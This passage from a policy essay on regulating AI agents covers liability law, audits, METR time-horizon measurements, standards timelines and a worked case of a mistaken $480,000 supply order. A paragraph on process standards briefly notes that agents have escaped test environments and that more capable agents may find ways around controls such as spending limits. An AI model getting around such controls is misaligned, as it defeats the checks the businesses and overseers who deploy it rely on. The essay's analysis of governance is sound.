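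Several firms may also contribute to a single action: the model's developer, the company that built the agent, the owner of a tool it used and the business that gave it the task. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem", because none of these firms has a complete view of the risk. The problem weakens even rules written for AI. The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to the system, but that link is hard to establish when several firms' products caused the harm together.

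European lawmakers have nevertheless relied more on existing liability law than on a special law for AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this directive treats software as a product and makes the producer strictly liable for defects, including those that arise as a system learns after release. If the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes a defect. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it will help people whom an agent injures but not a company that loses money because of one.

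### Audits of a product that keeps changing

An audit designed for payroll firms misled cloud buyers. An audit designed for agents avoids that mistake, but it can go out of date quickly. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, added five successive OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to its log of measurements between August 2025 and April 2026. By May it listed GPT-5.5 as not yet measured. A vendor that always used the newest model could have replaced the model its agent runs on five times between two annual audits.

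An agent can also behave differently in a new place. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic later tried again with better models and a second agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in the company's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An auditor who had seen it only in Anthropic's offices would have overrated it.

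Some failures are also likely to recur across customers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a GPT-5 agent's results on repeated attempts at software and similar tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors were spread evenly across tasks, repeating a task would usually produce mixed results. These tasks are not office work and GPT-5 is now an old model, but the result suggests that an agent could fail for many customers who give it the same difficult job. An audit of a small sample of jobs would miss this failure if the sample omitted that job.

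In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) propose a certificate that applies to one version of an agent and states what it may do, in which fields and with how much independence. They generated 1,800 test scenarios for agents in finance, insurance and healthcare. Scenarios derived from a structured description of each industry's rules covered 48.3 percent of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for the common method of inventing typical users. The advantage over asking a model to write tests disappeared after a statistical correction. Because the structured method still missed more than half of the requirements, a certificate based on it would need to list the untested ones.

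An account of a trial at a Vietnamese bank shows why testing the model alone is not enough. The bank ran an agent alongside its normal process to screen new customers. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The mistake was in the bank's configuration, so the model's developer could not have found it. Vietnamese law would have held the bank, not its vendor, liable for a missed match.

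The lesson about borrowed audits therefore applies even more strongly to agents. A certificate for one version, however, lapses with every update, so the vendor must either pay for new tests or keep the old model without the new one's fixes.

### Standards and advice against the clock

ISO allows three years to develop an ordinary standard and two for an accelerated one, counted from the end of the opening ballot. The European standards for high-risk AI are taking longer. The Commission requested them in May 2023 and now expects them in the last quarter of 2026, about 42 months later.

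METR's measurements give some idea of how much agents change in that time. METR pays human experts to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human time, that the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can handle, and agents usually finish them faster than the humans did. In its original paper, from March 2025, METR found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. The table shows what that rate, or half that rate, would mean over each drafting period.

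| Drafting period | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 14 months |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated ISO project, 24 months | 11 times | 3 times |
| Ordinary ISO project, 36 months | 35 times | 6 times |
| EU high-risk standards, about 42 months | 64 times | 8 times |

Recent growth may have been faster than either column shows. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If the best agents had reached 16 hours by then, the horizon had doubled roughly every three months since GPT-5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.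 A committee drafting a test of what agents can do has the same difficulty.

The horizon estimates are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises a more serious objection. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's work, it calculates that benchmark-based horizon estimates at 80 percent reliability are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Exaggeration by a constant factor would not affect the growth rates in the table, but slower growth would, and Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June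 and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts.

Equal multiples in task length may not mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even so, the slower rate gives a sixfold change while an ordinary project is being drafted, which would be enough to make a test of performance obsolete.

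Standards that describe a process or limit what an agent may do should last longer. IEC 62304, the process standard for medical software, remained useful as programming tools improved. A bank can refuse an agent's payments above $10,000 however capable the agent becomes. These controls still need review, because a more capable agent may find a way around them, as the agents that escaped test environments did.

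Advice needs review dates for the same reason. Singapore, for example, revised its framework for agents after four months. An expiry date is less useful, since most advice on agents only recommends precautions. The EU's Code of Practice is an exception because the AI Act's duties would remain without it. A fixed date can also slip when it depends on another body's work, as the start of the EU's high-risk duties did.

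### Permissions and purchases

The record only partly supports the idea that conditions on individual permissions can become the draft of a rule. The drone exemptions came too late to shape much of Part 107. A better example is the FDA's acceptance of change control plans before Congress authorised them.

Nobody needs permission to run an agent, and the US government's terms for early access to models are unpublished, so other firms have no conditions to copy. Agents also have such a wide range of uses that a permission for one use may be a poor guide to another. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively place nearly 40 percent in the AI Act's risk categories. They give the example of an agent that trains a company's staff, which may or may not count as vocational training. A permission to film from a drone is a useful precedent for the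 next film company, but a permission for an agent to order supplies is little help in judging the same agent when it screens job applicants. The lesson is more likely to hold where regulators already approve products one by one, as with medical devices.

Government purchasing terms still affect only firms that want to sell to the government, so they don't affect a firm that runs a downloaded model and has no government customers. But a few model developers supply a great many products, and if a government persuaded one of them to change the model itself, private customers would get the change too. Such a change could spread more widely than FedRAMP's requirements, which big cloud providers often met with separate versions for government. Model developers can also make separate versions, though, and a large buyer may use its power to remove safety conditions, as the Pentagon's dispute with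 Anthropic shows.

### Medicines, aircraft and the cloud as models

Several writers would borrow more than isolated lessons from earlier technologies. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for serious consideration of approval regulation for the most advanced AI, under which developers would need a regulator's consent, as drug companies do. It treats three of its ten recommendations as urgent and wants governments to pursue four more before applying such a system to frontier models. It also notes that the FDA had already approved more than 800 AI-enabled devices, but this is weaker support than it seems because almost all of them came through the 510(k) route, which relies on resemblance to older products.

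Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024), which *Certified Safe* cites. They think FDA-style approval fits AI poorly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many firms help build and use a model. An agent may also change after testing, when its maker changes the model or its user connects it to a new tool, while a drug keeps the same formula after its trials.

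Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting give clinical trials and aviation more reliable information than private incentives would. Their study simulates a market for AI benchmarks, so it does not test whether these measures would work for agents. But they would suit agents better than a single approval because they continue after a product is on sale.

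Aviation also has a detailed software standard, DO-178C. Tuan and Sanyal mention it alongside IEC 62304 and the car industry's ISO 26262, and find no equivalent for business agents. DO-178C has five levels, and at the strictest, testers must show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the result by itself. They can't do this for a language model, because no programmer has written out its decisions. But engineers could test the ordinary code around the model this way, including spending limits and permission checks.

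Gardhouse and colleagues object to regulating AI as a product, because an agent's risks depend on where it works and which tools it may use, and both can change without anyone altering the product. They would look to laws that already govern those settings, such as contract, tort and financial regulation. They are also dissatisfied with the American states' alternative of regulating the largest developers, because a small firm can also build or use a dangerous agent.

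The cloud model is already in use for AI agents. Vendors can obtain certificates that resemble SOC 2 reports, and buyers are adding terms to contracts. This approach suits a market where several firms depend on one another and no agency licenses them, but it protects outsiders poorly. A cloud customer has accepted a contract and can ask for a report, while a person whose records an agent deletes may have no dealings with the agent's owner or suppliers.

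### A mistaken order

Suppose a food manufacturer uses an AI purchasing agent that a software firm built on a large developer's model. An employee asks it to reorder 200 cartons of gloves at the usual $60 each. The supplier has begun selling gloves in pallets of 40 cartons, and the agent orders 200 pallets. The bill is $480,000 instead of $12,000.

American law on electronic agents probably binds the manufacturer, which may also have given its agent apparent authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that this arises when one party's words or conduct lead another to reasonably believe that an agent may act for it. If the agent has ordered gloves for a year and the manufacturer has always paid, a private rule against orders above $20,000 will not protect the manufacturer unless the supplier knew about it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that a person who exceeds their authority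 becomes liable for doing so. The manufacturer would have that remedy against a human buyer but not against software, which has no money and owes no duties.

The manufacturer's best argument is that the supplier should have noticed the mistake. A court may release a buyer from a serious mistake if the seller had reason to know of it, and an order 40 times the usual size is good evidence that the supplier did. If that argument fails, the manufacturer can still limit its loss by keeping the five pallets it wanted and refusing the other 195, worth $468,000. If the supplier resells them for 90 percent of the price, it can claim the $46,800 difference plus its expenses.

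The manufacturer may then try to pass the loss on. *Acting with AI* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to arrange meetings at Davos and it agrees to a five-figure sponsorship, and argues that the general request should not authorise such a payment. Under its proposal, which courts would have to adopt, the developer, tool provider or deployer may be liable if the agent could agree to terms without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. Many American courts would reject a negligence claim here because the loss is purely financial, so the manufacturer would have to rely on its contracts.

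The manufacturer's contract is probably with the software firm, which has its own contract with the model's developer. If the manufacturer pays $2,000 a month and its contract caps liability at a year's fees, it can recover at most $24,000, about half its loss. It must first show that the software firm broke a promise, and standard terms often tell customers to check what the agent does. The developer has no reason to intervene, since ordering too many gloves does not breach its usage policy.

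The manufacturer's insurer would probably not pay either. A general liability policy would not apply because a poor purchase is not an injury or property damage. A cyber policy may require an intruder, and nobody broke in. If the software firm had insured against its agent's mistakes, its insurer might contribute to any sum the firm owed. The manufacturer's insurer might never hear about the order, in which case it could not ask for a spending limit at the next renewal.

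The manufacturer's financial auditor arrives months later and checks mainly that the accounts record the gloves and the debt correctly. If company policy requires a manager to approve orders above $20,000, the auditor may report that no manager approved this one. Without such a policy, the auditor may have nothing to report. An auditor preparing a SOC 2 report on the software firm would look at things like who had access to its systems, and the agent was supposed to have access.

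No regulator is likely to act. The AI Act does not list ordering supplies as a high-risk use, and the state laws on frontier models concern far larger harms. The FTC might take an interest if the software firm had advertised that its agent never exceeds a budget, especially if many customers complained. A bank supervisor would get involved only if the buyer were a bank.

Several firms could have stopped the order cheaply. The manufacturer could have had its bank or its ordering system block large purchases, the software firm could have asked for confirmation, and the supplier could have set its website to check the quantity. None of them had a specific legal duty to do so.

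The change from cartons to pallets may have caused the same error at dozens of other companies that use the agent. Each would see one bad order and settle it privately. Drone operators with exemptions had to report malfunctions to the FAA, but the manufacturer has nobody to report the agent's error to. Even if the software firm works out the cause, no rule written for agents requires it to warn its other customers.
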